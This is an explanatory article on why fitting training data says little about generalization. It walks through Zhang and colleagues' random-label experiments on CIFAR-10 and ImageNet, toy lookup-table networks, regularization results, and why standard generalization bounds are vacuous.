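# Fitting neural networks to random labels, and what equal training loss conceals

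## What a training loss measures, and two ways to bring it to zero

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a probability for each kind of object the photograph might show. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the outputs match the answers people have supplied for a set of examples. These steps reduce the training loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts those answers.

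A network can reach a low training loss by storing its examples one by one, or by computing the answers from some regularity that also covers examples outside the training set. We can't tell which it did from the loss alone. This matters in practice because large networks can fit their training data purely by storing it. Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers to fit random labels almost perfectly, even though there was no regularity to find.

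### From scores to a loss

In classification, each training example has an input and a label, which is the correct class from a fixed list. The network computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *Softmax Regression*, from the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a picture that might show a cat, a chicken or a dog. Logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

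The usual loss for such a network is cross-entropy. For one example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The training loss is the average over all n training examples:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability the model assigns to the correct label of example i. If the picture above shows a chicken, its loss is −log 0.69, about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is −log 0.10, about 2.30, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

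Gradient descent lowers L by finding the direction of change in each weight that would reduce the loss, then moving all the weights slightly in those directions. For the chicken picture, the pull on each logit is the target (1 for chicken, 0 for the others) minus the predicted probability. The chicken logit gets an upward pull of 0.31, while the cat and dog logits get downward pulls of 0.21 and 0.10. The weights shift to move the logits in those directions, and the procedure repeats with other examples.

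Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities a network assigns to the correct labels of the training examples. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to those labels have the same loss, however they compute them.

### Why perfect accuracy is not zero loss

Training error is a cruder measure than loss. It is the share of training examples that the network classifies wrongly when its answer is the class with the highest probability. A network with no training error has 100% training accuracy, and fitting every training example in this way is called interpolation. Its loss can still be large. With five classes, a network that gives the right class a probability of 0.21 and each of the others 0.1975 is correct, but its loss is 1.56, close to the 1.61 it would have if it spread the probability evenly.

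In the other direction, *Exploiting Subgradient Sparsity in Max-Plus Neural Networks* (2026) includes a short proof that if the loss on every single example is below log 2 (about 0.69), training accuracy is 100%. A loss below log 2 means the correct label has a probability above one half, so no other class can match it. The average loss must be lower to give the same guarantee. Since no example has a negative loss, an average below log 2 divided by n, the number of examples, guarantees that every answer is right. For 15 examples, that threshold is 0.046. Above it, mistakes are possible. For example, if fourteen correct answers each have probability 0.999 and the remaining example has 0.4 on the right label and 0.6 on a wrong one, the average loss is 0.062.

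After a network gets every training answer right, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Suppose there are five classes, and the network gives the correct one a logit of z and the other four a logit of zero. The loss is log(1 + 4e^(−z)), which is 0.905 at z = 1, 0.027 at z = 5 and 0.00018 at z = 10. Training error is zero in all three cases, but no finite logits bring the loss to exactly zero. Dive into Deep Learning includes an exercise on the consequence for a network with a single layer of weights. If some weights classify every training example correctly, multiplying them by ever larger factors drives the loss toward zero, so the training loss has no minimum.

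Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe the same push toward larger logits in deeper networks. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, works against this push, and training settles where the two balance. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) reports networks whose outputs grew so large that the computed loss was rounded to exactly 0. "Zero loss" is therefore shorthand for a loss very close to zero, while training error can be exactly zero.

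### New examples and the generalization gap

People usually want a network for inputs whose answers they don't already know. To estimate its error on those inputs, they set aside a test set of examples from the same source and don't train on it. The generalization gap is the error on new examples minus the error on the training set. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* points out that when training error is zero, the gap equals the error on new examples.

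A good fit to the training set is sometimes informative about the gap between training and test error. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* trains a single-layer classifier on 60,000 small pictures of clothing. It gets about 84% of them right, and about 83% of 10,000 pictures held back from training. The classifier has only 7,850 adjustable numbers, too few to memorize 60,000 images, so it must reach 84% using patterns that many pictures share. This argument fails for a network large enough to memorize the whole training set. In that case, according to the textbook, low training error neither guarantees low error on new examples nor rules it out.

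### Three ways to add modulo 5

Addition modulo 5 is a small example. It adds two whole numbers from 0 to 4 and keeps the remainder after division by 5, so 3 + 4 gives 2. There are 25 ordered pairs, of which 15 form the training set and the other 10 the test set. One can write down by hand three networks that fit the training set. They use hidden units, which are the intermediate quantities a network computes between its input and its output.

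The first network has 15 hidden units. Each switches on for one training pair and adds 10 to the logit of that pair's answer. The weights therefore act as a lookup table that stores the answer to each training pair. On a test pair, no unit switches on, so the five logits are all zero and the network can only guess, which gives the right answer 20% of the time.

The second adds the two numbers and has nine hidden units, one for each possible sum from 0 to 8. The units for sums of 2 and 7 both add 10 to the logit for 2. This solution is rule-like because it computes answers from structure that many pairs share, and it is right on all 25 pairs.

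The third is a lookup table again, but with 25 hidden units, one for every pair, including the ten outside the training set.

| Network | Training error | Training loss | Accuracy on the 10 test pairs | Loss on the 10 test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of 15 answers | 0 | 0.00018 | 20% (guessing) | 1.61 |
| Rule, (a + b) mod 5 | 0 | 0.00018 | 100% | 0.00018 |
| Table of 25 answers | 0 | 0.00018 | 100% | 0.00018 |

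All three networks have exactly the same training loss because they give identical probabilities on the training pairs. For the 15-answer table and the rule, equal loss hides a difference in behavior on new inputs. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) note in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that there are always classifiers that fit the given data perfectly but behave differently on unseen cases. Here, each of the ten test pairs could have any of five answers, so there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, ways to fill in the rest of the table. All of them have zero training error, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer the one that agrees with the rule everywhere. Testing on new data can expose this difference.

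The rule and the 25-answer table give the same output on every possible input but compute it differently, so no test pair can distinguish them. Telling them apart requires inspecting their internal units, or changing those units and observing the effect on the outputs. For example, disabling the rule's unit for a sum of 4 spoils five answers (0 + 4, 1 + 3, 2 + 2, 3 + 1 and 4 + 0), while disabling any one unit in the table spoils only one.

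### Identical outputs from different workings

Training on 15 pairs would hardly ever produce the third network, because the ten missing answers are not in the training data and a network that filled them in at random would get them all right about once in ten million attempts. Success on new inputs is therefore good evidence that a network is not just a table of the training answers, but it doesn't show which other computation the network performs. Varma and colleagues rely on this in a simulation of how networks move from memorizing to generalizing. Their "generalising" component is itself a hard-coded lookup table, but because it also contains the test answers, it has the same effect on the loss curves as a rule would.

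Trained networks can also produce the same output through different internal computations. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that turn a pixel's coordinates into its color, so a single picture shows a network's output for every input on the grid. One of these networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. The researchers used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull.

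The two pictures are effectively identical. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. Changing certain single weights alters one feature in an orderly way, such as the height of the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show an irregular patchwork that becomes symmetric only at the output, and changing the weights distorts the skull in ways that don't match any feature. Every pixel was in the training data, so no new input could have revealed the difference. The authors suspect that large models have the same disorder inside, but the skull is a toy case and can't establish that.

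The contrast also appears without breeding pictures. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to draw a butterfly and added a term to one network's loss that rewarded regular internal patterns. Their drawings were nearly identical, but the hidden activity of the network with the added term followed the butterfly's symmetry much more closely.

An internal difference between networks is not always a difference in computation, though. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, compared networks by which inputs produce similar hidden activity. They found that networks computing exactly the same function can be almost uncorrelated on this measure. Some of that variation comes from activity that doesn't affect the output, such as that of a hidden unit whose outgoing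 weight is zero. Whether two networks compute differently also depends on the level of description. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks trained on modular addition can arrive at different algorithms, while *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats those algorithms as low-level variants of a single abstract one.

### Between a table and a rule

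Much of what networks do probably falls somewhere between a lookup table and a rule. The nearest-neighbor method is a simple example. It stores the entire training set and gives each new input the label of the most similar stored example. Its training error is always zero, yet under mild conditions its predictions approach the best possible ones as the data grow, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* explains. How well it does on a limited training set depends on whether the measure of similarity suits the task. The obvious measure works badly for addition modulo 5, because if the closest stored pair differs by one in one of its two numbers, its answer is off by one.

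Lookup tables can also generalize when they are combined. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) confirmed that a single lookup table is useless on new inputs, then connected many small tables, each with only a few inputs, into a layered network. On several tasks made from standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs, the network performed well above chance on new examples and came closer to ordinary learning methods than a single table did.

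Large language models seem to do arithmetic in a similarly mixed way. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced several models' answers to a sparse set of neurons that each implement a simple heuristic, such as responding when one of the numbers falls within a certain range. No single heuristic is enough to give the answer, but together they account for most of the models' accuracy. The researchers classify this combination as neither memorization nor a robust algorithm.

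## The 2016 experiment: image classifiers fitted to random labels

The three networks for addition modulo 5 show that a table and a rule can have the same training loss, but their weights were written by hand. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether ordinary image classifiers, trained in the usual way, would reach zero training error when there was no rule to find. They gave each training photograph a random label and changed nothing else. The networks fitted these labels perfectly or almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on new photographs.

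### The logic of a randomization test

Statisticians use randomization tests to see what a measurement looks like when there is nothing to detect. For example, they can test a drug by shuffling the record of which patients received it and recomputing the difference in recovery. If shuffled records often give a difference as large as the original, the original is weak evidence that the drug works.

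Zhang and colleagues did something similar with image labels. They copied the training set and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the list of classes, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "airplane". The images, the network and the training procedure stayed the same. Their 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, explains that this comparison can test any proposed measure of generalization. If the measure comes out the same for a network trained on the true labels and one trained on the random labels, it can't show whether a network will generalize, because the random labels leave nothing to generalize. Training error fails this test because it is the same for both networks.

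The random labels have to stay fixed across epochs, which are the repeated passes through the training set. A network can learn to call a particular picture of a dog an "airplane" only if the picture has that label in every epoch. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the labels change in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They attached an extra output layer to a classifier to predict random labels, and when they reshuffled those labels every epoch, the layer's accuracy stayed at about chance.

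### Data, networks and settings

Most of the runs used CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The researchers cropped each image to 28 by 28 pixels, or 2,352 numbers at three color values per pixel. They then rescaled each image's values to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

They trained four networks on these images. Two were multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before it. One had a single hidden layer of 512 units, and the other had three such layers. The other two were smaller versions of AlexNet and Inception, which are convolutional networks and apply the same small filters at every position in an image. All four had between 24 and 35 weights per training image.

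The researchers trained the networks with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. The step size, or learning rate, started at 0.1 for Inception and 0.01 for the others and shrank by 5% every epoch. In the main runs, they turned off all explicit regularizers, which are techniques added to training to discourage overfitting. They used the same settings for true and random labels.

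They also trained a full-size Inception v3 on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they compared six versions of the data:

| Condition | What the network trains on | What could carry over to new images |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | The original images and labels | Everything the images reveal about their classes |
| Partly corrupted labels | Each label becomes a random class with probability p | The pattern in the labels that survive |
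| Random labels | Every label is random | Nothing |
| Shuffled pixels | One rearrangement of the pixels, the same for all training and test images | The same information, but with neighboring pixels scattered |
| Random pixels | A different rearrangement for each image | At most the image's overall colors |
| Gaussian noise | Pixels drawn from a bell curve with the mean and variance of the real data | Nothing |

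### Training and test accuracy

The small Inception network reached 100% training accuracy with either labeling. Its test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, where guessing gives 10%. The other CIFAR-10 networks show much the same contrast, again without explicit regularizers:

| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
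|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small Inception without batch normalization | 1,649,402 | 100% | 82.00% | 100% | 10.12% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

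(Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using each batch's statistics. It usually steadies training.)

Zhang and colleagues write that AlexNet and the perceptrons all reach zero loss on random labels, but the accuracies they report are slightly lower than that implies. AlexNet still got about 90 of the 50,000 images wrong, and the perceptron with one hidden layer got about 330 wrong.

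A label drawn from ten equally likely classes carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits of information. To reproduce all 50,000 labels, a trained network's weights must therefore hold about 166,000 bits about them. The small Inception network has about ten weights for each of these bits, so by this count it has more than enough capacity.

Trained on ImageNet with random labels, Inception v3 reached 95.20% accuracy on the training images and 0.11% on the test images, where guessing gives 0.1%. With the true labels, it reached 99.53% and 59.80%.

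People disagreed about whether the results were surprising. Hartford quotes both sides in a slide presentation named after the paper, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. The summary review for the ICLR conference, which gave the paper a best-paper award in 2017, called it "groundbreaking", while the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich found the results "completely unsurprising". Dietterich had a point about capacity, since there was good reason to think that networks with this many weights could represent any labeling of the training set. But it was less obvious that gradient descent would find such weights using settings chosen for real labels. *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, a commentary published with the 2021 version, credits the paper with raising the question in the commentary's title. A LessWrong post from about ten years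 after the experiment is titled *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, though its author admits that the title exaggerates.

### Why noise was quicker to fit than mislabeled photographs

The small Inception network fitted all the altered versions of CIFAR-10, but at different speeds. Real photographs with random labels were the slowest, and the loss started to fall sooner on random pixels and on Gaussian noise. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), a blog post with the same title as the paper, notes that this contradicts the guess that pure noise would take longest.

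Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images may be easier to fit because they differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do. To fit random labels on photographs, a network may have to classify one airplane against a blue sky as a frog and a nearly identical one as a truck. It must then amplify some small difference between the two images until the outputs differ completely.

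Geometry makes the suggestion plausible. After rescaling, each image is a point in a space of 2,352 dimensions, and the squared distance between two images is 2 × 2,352 × (1 − r), where r is the correlation between their pixel values. Two independent noise images have a correlation close to zero, so they are about 69 units apart, and almost all such pairs are between 65 and 72 units apart. Two photographs with a correlation of 0.8 are only about 31 units apart.

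Later measurements give this explanation some support. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024), Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues looked for the largest training set that a network could fit without error. They found that both perceptrons and convolutional networks could fit more images when the inputs were Gaussian noise, and they offered the same explanation. The perceptrons even fitted more noise images than correctly labeled photographs.

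*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) reran three of the conditions on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. Random pixels again took fewer epochs to fit than random labels, but they needed the widest networks of the three conditions, and some of the runs were unstable. So noise images seem quicker to fit when the network is large enough, but they aren't easier in every sense.

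### Partly corrupted labels

Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of corrupted labels, p, from 0 to 1. They replaced each corrupted label with a random draw from all ten classes, so about one in ten corrupted labels was still correct by chance. At p = 0.5, about 55% of all labels were correct.

The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of label corruption. As corruption increased, fitting took longer and test error rose steadily toward 90%, the error of random guessing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks learn whatever signal is left in the labels and fit the rest by brute force. A single network can therefore combine the two kinds of solution, and its zero training error does not show the proportions.

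Test error rose steadily as more labels were corrupted. If the network had stored the wrong labels as isolated exceptions and kept an intact rule for everything else, test error would have stayed low until few correct labels were left. Part of the rise must come from having fewer correct labels to learn from, but this experiment can't separate that effect from damage done by the stored exceptions.

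### How easily the networks fitted random labels

The paper's central finding is that "deep neural networks easily fit random labels". They fit true labels even more easily.

Networks took longer to fit random labels than true ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the extra training time as a small constant factor, and Hartford's slides put it at about three. With random labels, the loss hardly changes at first, but falls quickly once it starts to drop. Attri and Guth, using a different network, fitted a curve to the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy. For the full 50,000 images, the curve gives about 12 epochs with true labels and 36 with random ones, which is also a factor of three. Neither result is very firm, because Attri and Guth ran each configuration only once and, as noted in the blog post, the 2016 plots have no error bars.

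The shrinking learning rate complicates the 2016 comparison. After 50 epochs, it is about 8% of its starting value, so a network that starts fitting late has to do so in smaller steps. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore uses a constant rate to compare random and true labels. Its experiments also include an LSTM, a type of network for sequences such as text, that lacked the capacity to memorize all of its randomly labeled data.

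There was a gap on ImageNet too. Inception v3, trained without regularizers, got about 61,500 training images wrong with random labels and about 6,000 with true ones. Zhang and colleagues think some tuning would probably have closed the gap. That is reasonable, since they did no tuning, but they didn't show that it would.

The gap becomes much larger when a network has few weights relative to the number of images. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained networks on increasingly large samples from a pool of 20 million synthetic photographs, restarting from random weights each time, until the networks could no longer classify every training image correctly. They checked that training had reached a minimum of the loss, to rule out failures caused by stopping too early. The networks could fit far fewer images with random labels than with correct ones. Convolutional networks could fit more correctly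 labeled images than they had weights, presumably because one pattern is enough to classify many images.

The CIFAR-10 runs could hardly have revealed this difference, because even the smallest network had 24 weights per image. The networks reached equal training accuracy partly because they had so much spare capacity.

### What regularizers changed

In 2016, regularization would have been a natural explanation for the gap between 85.75% and 9.78%. On this view, large networks can memorize, but regularizers stop them from doing so. Zhang and colleagues tested three regularizers. Weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout sets a random selection of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step, and data augmentation alters the training images in ways that shouldn't affect their class, such as cropping or flipping them.

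Weight decay did not stop most of the networks from memorizing random labels, which suggests that it doesn't work by making memorization impossible. With weight decay at its default strength, small Inception and the perceptron with three hidden layers fitted all 50,000 random labels, and the perceptron with one hidden layer fitted 99.21% of them. AlexNet was the only network for which weight decay separated the two labelings. It failed to converge on random labels but reached 100% training accuracy on true labels with the same regularizer.

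Augmentation made fitting slower but didn't prevent it. Small Inception reached 99.93% with random cropping, and 99.28% with flips and rotations of up to 25 degrees. For these two runs, the researchers trained for more epochs and changed a decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999. They call it the weight decay factor, but the numbers match the learning rate schedule. Because the network sees a newly altered version of each photograph in every epoch, reaching this accuracy requires it to attach the random label to the photograph in all its variants, rather than store one exact array of pixels.

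The researchers also tested whether networks trained on true labels need regularizers to generalize. On CIFAR-10, small Inception reached a test accuracy of 89.05% with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither. Nearly all of that difference came from cropping. Weight decay changed the test accuracy of every CIFAR-10 network by less than two points, and sometimes lowered it. The choice of architecture mattered far more. Small Inception scored 33 points higher than the perceptron with three hidden layers.

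Regularizers had a larger effect on ImageNet (a dash marks combinations that the paper doesn't report):

| Regularizers on Inception v3 | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.53% | 59.80% | 95.20% |
| Weight decay | 90.60% | 67.18% | 87.81% |
| Weight decay and dropout | – | – | 91.18% |
| Augmentation | 92.33% | 72.95% | – |
| All three | 92.18% | 77.84% | – |

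Removing all three regularizers lowered test accuracy by 18 points, which is a lot in practice. But the remaining 59.80% is still about 600 times the rate of guessing among 1,000 classes, so most of the network's ability to generalize doesn't depend on them. With weight decay alone, the network fitted 90.60% of the true labels and 87.81% of the random ones, but its test accuracy was 67.18% after training on true labels and 0.12% after training on random ones.

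Two other common practices had smaller effects. Removing batch normalization lowered small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 82.00%. Early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network that did best on held-out data during training, could have raised the unregularized ImageNet result from 59.80% to at most 63.16%. It did not help on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling generalization error. Their results are consistent with this, but regularizers can still limit memorization. Becker and colleagues trained a network on the true labels of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and measured how well an extra output layer could predict random labels from the network's last hidden layer. Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (training toward slightly less than full confidence)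 each lowered that layer's accuracy. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that weight decay and label smoothing reduce the number of images a network can fit. The likely explanation is that regularizers at their usual strengths lower capacity, but most of the networks in the 2016 experiment still had enough to fit the random labels.

### A two-layer network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that quite a small network can fit any labels at all. For n distinct inputs, each a list of d numbers, they construct a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights that gives any desired answer on every input. Its hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero:

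$$c(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a\cdot x - b_j,\ 0)$$

The vector a has d entries, and there are n thresholds b_j and n output weights w_j, which gives 2n + d in all.

The proof begins by reducing each input to a single number. The product a·x gives the position of x along the direction a. Two different inputs share a position only if a is exactly perpendicular to the difference between them. There are finitely many pairs of inputs, so almost any choice of a gives all n inputs different positions. Number the inputs so that their positions increase, t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ, and put one threshold just before each of them:

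$$b_1 < t_1 < b_2 < t_2 < \dots < b_n < t_n$$

Hidden unit j is then off for every input before the j-th and on from the j-th onward. For the first input only unit 1 is on, so w₁ alone determines the answer, and there is exactly one value of w₁ that makes it right. For the second input, units 1 and 2 are on. With w₁ already settled, some value of w₂ corrects whatever error remains, and because unit 2 is off for the first input, the correction leaves the first answer alone. The same step works for every later input:

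$$w_i = \frac{y_i - \sum_{j<i} w_j\,(t_i - b_j)}{t_i - b_i}$$

Here y_i is the desired answer for input i. Each threshold lies before its input, so the denominator is positive and the division is always defined. Equivalently, the matrix of hidden outputs is triangular with nonzero diagonal entries, so it has an inverse. The argument holds for any set of answers.

Take the inputs 1, 2 and 3, with a = 1 and thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The hidden units output (0.5, 0, 0) for the first input, (1.5, 0.5, 0) for the second and (2.5, 1.5, 0.5) for the third. Suppose the labels are 1, 0 and 1:

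- Input 1 requires 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2.
- Input 2 requires 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6.
- Input 3 requires 2.5 × 2 + 1.5 × (−6) + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10.

If the labels are instead 1, 2 and 3, which follow the rule y = x, the same steps give w = (2, −2, 2). The fit is again exact, but training has only adjusted the output at those three points, and the network does not follow the rule beyond them. At x = 4 its output is 3.5 × 2 − 2.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 2 = 5, not 4. From x = 2.5 onward the output is 2x − 3, so the error keeps growing after x = 3, and at x = 10 the output is 17 instead of 10.

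The same network can also express the rule. If the first threshold is 0 instead of 0.5, the procedure gives w = (1, 0, 0), and the network outputs x for every positive input. Both settings have zero error on the three examples, and the proof allows either threshold.

Each example in this construction gets its own hidden unit, much like the 15-unit table for addition modulo 5, but a unit here stays on for all later inputs, so each new weight has to compensate for the earlier ones. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained can't all have worked this way. For CIFAR-10, the construction would need 50,000 hidden units, although only 102,352 weights. The perceptron with one hidden layer had over a million weights but just 512 hidden units, or about one for every 98 images. It still fitted 99.34% of the random labels, so each unit must have helped to fit many images.

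In theory, much smaller networks can also fit arbitrary labels. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) traces this work back to a 1988 result by Baum. If the inputs aren't too close together, a deep network needs only about √n weights to fit n examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and holding d fixed. Such networks store the labels of many examples in the binary digits of a single weight and extract them layer by layer.

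These proofs show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. Zhang and colleagues construct the weights without gradient descent, using all the inputs to set the thresholds and then solving for the output weights. Their construction needs only about two weights per example once n is large compared with d, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that the networks they trained could usually fit far fewer randomly labeled images than they had weights. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet runs provide the evidence that training can fit random labels, but they don't show what kind of fit it finds.

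## What the result means for theories of generalization

On CIFAR-10, small Inception's generalization gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. Only the labels differed between the two runs, so the images, the architecture and the training settings can't explain why the gaps differed.

Learning theory usually explains a small gap between training and test error with a generalization bound, an upper limit on test error that holds with high probability. Many bounds depend only on the architecture or the training procedure, so they have the same value whether the labels are real or random. Such a bound must allow the 90-point gap found with random labels, so it is too loose to explain the 14-point gap found with real ones.

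### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random labels. Take n inputs and toss a coin to give each one a label of +1 or −1. Then find the function in the class that agrees best with these labels, scoring +1 for each match and −1 for each mismatch, and divide its total score by n. The complexity is the average of this result over all possible coin tosses:

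$$R_n(H) = \text{average over coin tosses of } \max_{h \in H} \frac{s_1 h(x_1) + s_2 h(x_2) + \dots + s_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

Here H is the class, h(x_i) is the output of a function h in H on input i, and s_i is the label the coin toss gave that input. A class with only one function has complexity 0, because on average that function matches half the labels. A class that can produce every labeling has complexity 1.

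Zhang and colleagues point out how closely this definition resembles their experiment. Since their networks fitted random labels almost perfectly, the complexity of the corresponding class should be close to 1. (The definition is for two classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, but they expect the same result in a two-class version.)

In the form that Wilson (2025) gives in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

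$$\text{error on new examples} \le \text{training error} + 2\,R_n(H) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.018. If the training error is 0 and the complexity is 1, the bound is 2.02. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out. The 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, notes that theorists usually apply the bound to the losses rather than the outputs. When the loss counts errors, this halves the complexity, but the bound is still 1.02.

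Even with this correction, guaranteeing at most 20% error would require a class whose best function matched only about 59% of random two-way labels, but the networks matched nearly all of the random labels they were trained on.

### VC dimension and uniform stability

The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs on which it can produce every possible two-way labeling. The corresponding bound adds a term proportional to √(d ln n / n) to the training error, where d is the VC dimension. If d were far below 25,000, the class could produce only a tiny fraction of the labelings of 50,000 images, and a network would have almost no chance of fitting random labels. But with d = 25,000 the square root is already about 2.3, so this bound is no more useful than the last. The number of weights is not a reliable substitute for d either. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example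 of the curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable number and an infinite VC dimension.

A training procedure is uniformly stable if replacing any single training example hardly changes its results, whatever the data. Training on random labels can't have this property. If a photograph is missing from the training set, the network can only guess its random label and is right 10% of the time, but it is almost always right if the photograph is included. A single example therefore makes nearly the largest possible difference to the result on that photograph. Some weaker definitions of stability take the data into account, but Zhang and colleagues note that theorists have had difficulty using them.

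A theorist might instead count only the functions that gradient descent can reach, which could be a small part of the class. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that this is unlikely to help, because in the experiment the same procedure, with the same settings, reached weights that fit random labels, so the reachable functions are also a rich class. The remaining option is to study the particular solution that training finds on particular data.

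### The exact fit with the smallest norm

Zhang and colleagues began with linear models, for which it is possible to calculate the solution gradient descent finds. A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. If there are more weights than training examples, and no example's features are a weighted sum of the other examples' features, infinitely many settings of the weights fit any set of answers exactly.

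Suppose a linear model has one training input, (1, 2), with target 5. The weights (1, 2) give 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, but so do (5, 0) and (3, 1). Gradient descent changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. If it starts from zero, it can reach only multiples of (1, 2), and of these only (1, 2) fits the target. On a new input of (2, 1), this solution predicts 4, while (5, 0) predicts 10.

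The solution w that gradient descent finds also has the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) of any exact fit. Any other exact fit differs from w by a vector v that leaves all the training outputs unchanged, so v must be perpendicular to every training input. Since w is a linear combination of those inputs, v is perpendicular to w as well. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared norm of w + v is the squared norm of w plus that of v, which is larger than the squared norm of w.

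This preference comes from the procedure, because nothing in the loss favors small weights. It can also work well in practice. Zhang and colleagues exactly fitted the training labels of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a kernel method, which fits a linear model to a very large set of features computed from the pixels. With no regularization, the test error was 1.2%, and the calculation took less than three minutes on an ordinary workstation.

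The norm alone, however, does not predict test error. When the researchers first processed the digits with a wavelet transform, which picks out local patterns such as strokes, the test error fell to 0.6%, but the norm rose from about 220 to about 390. These norms measure weights on different features, so the norm may still be useful for comparing solutions that use the same features. Zhang and colleagues note that a solution also forced to fit random labels on the test images has a much larger norm. But the norm can't explain why one set of features works better than another, and choosing features is a large part of what a neural network does.

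### Norms and margins of trained networks

In deeper networks, the norm has an additional problem, because training on cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights even when the answers no longer change. A useful measure must therefore compare the size of the weights with the size of the outputs. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, did this with the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. They proved a bound that grows with the ratio

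$$\frac{\text{spectral complexity}}{\text{margin}}$$

The spectral complexity is mainly the largest factor by which each layer's weights can stretch a signal, multiplied across the layers. If this product is large, a small change in the image can cause a large change in the output. A network needs this sensitivity to give different labels to nearly identical photographs, so training on random labels should produce small margins relative to the network's complexity.

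Bartlett and colleagues tested a measure that divides a network's margins by its spectral complexity, using AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. The raw margins were similar for true and random labels, but the normalized margins were clearly smaller for random labels. The measure can therefore distinguish true labels from random ones, which label-blind measures cannot do. It separates difficult tasks from impossible ones less well, since it rated CIFAR-100 with true labels about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

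Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared several combinations of norm and margin in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017). They trained convolutional networks on the same 10,000 correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images, plus different numbers of randomly labeled images. All the networks had zero error on the correctly labeled images, but those that had fitted more randomly labeled images had higher test error and higher norms. These measures could therefore distinguish between networks that did equally well on the correctly labeled training images.

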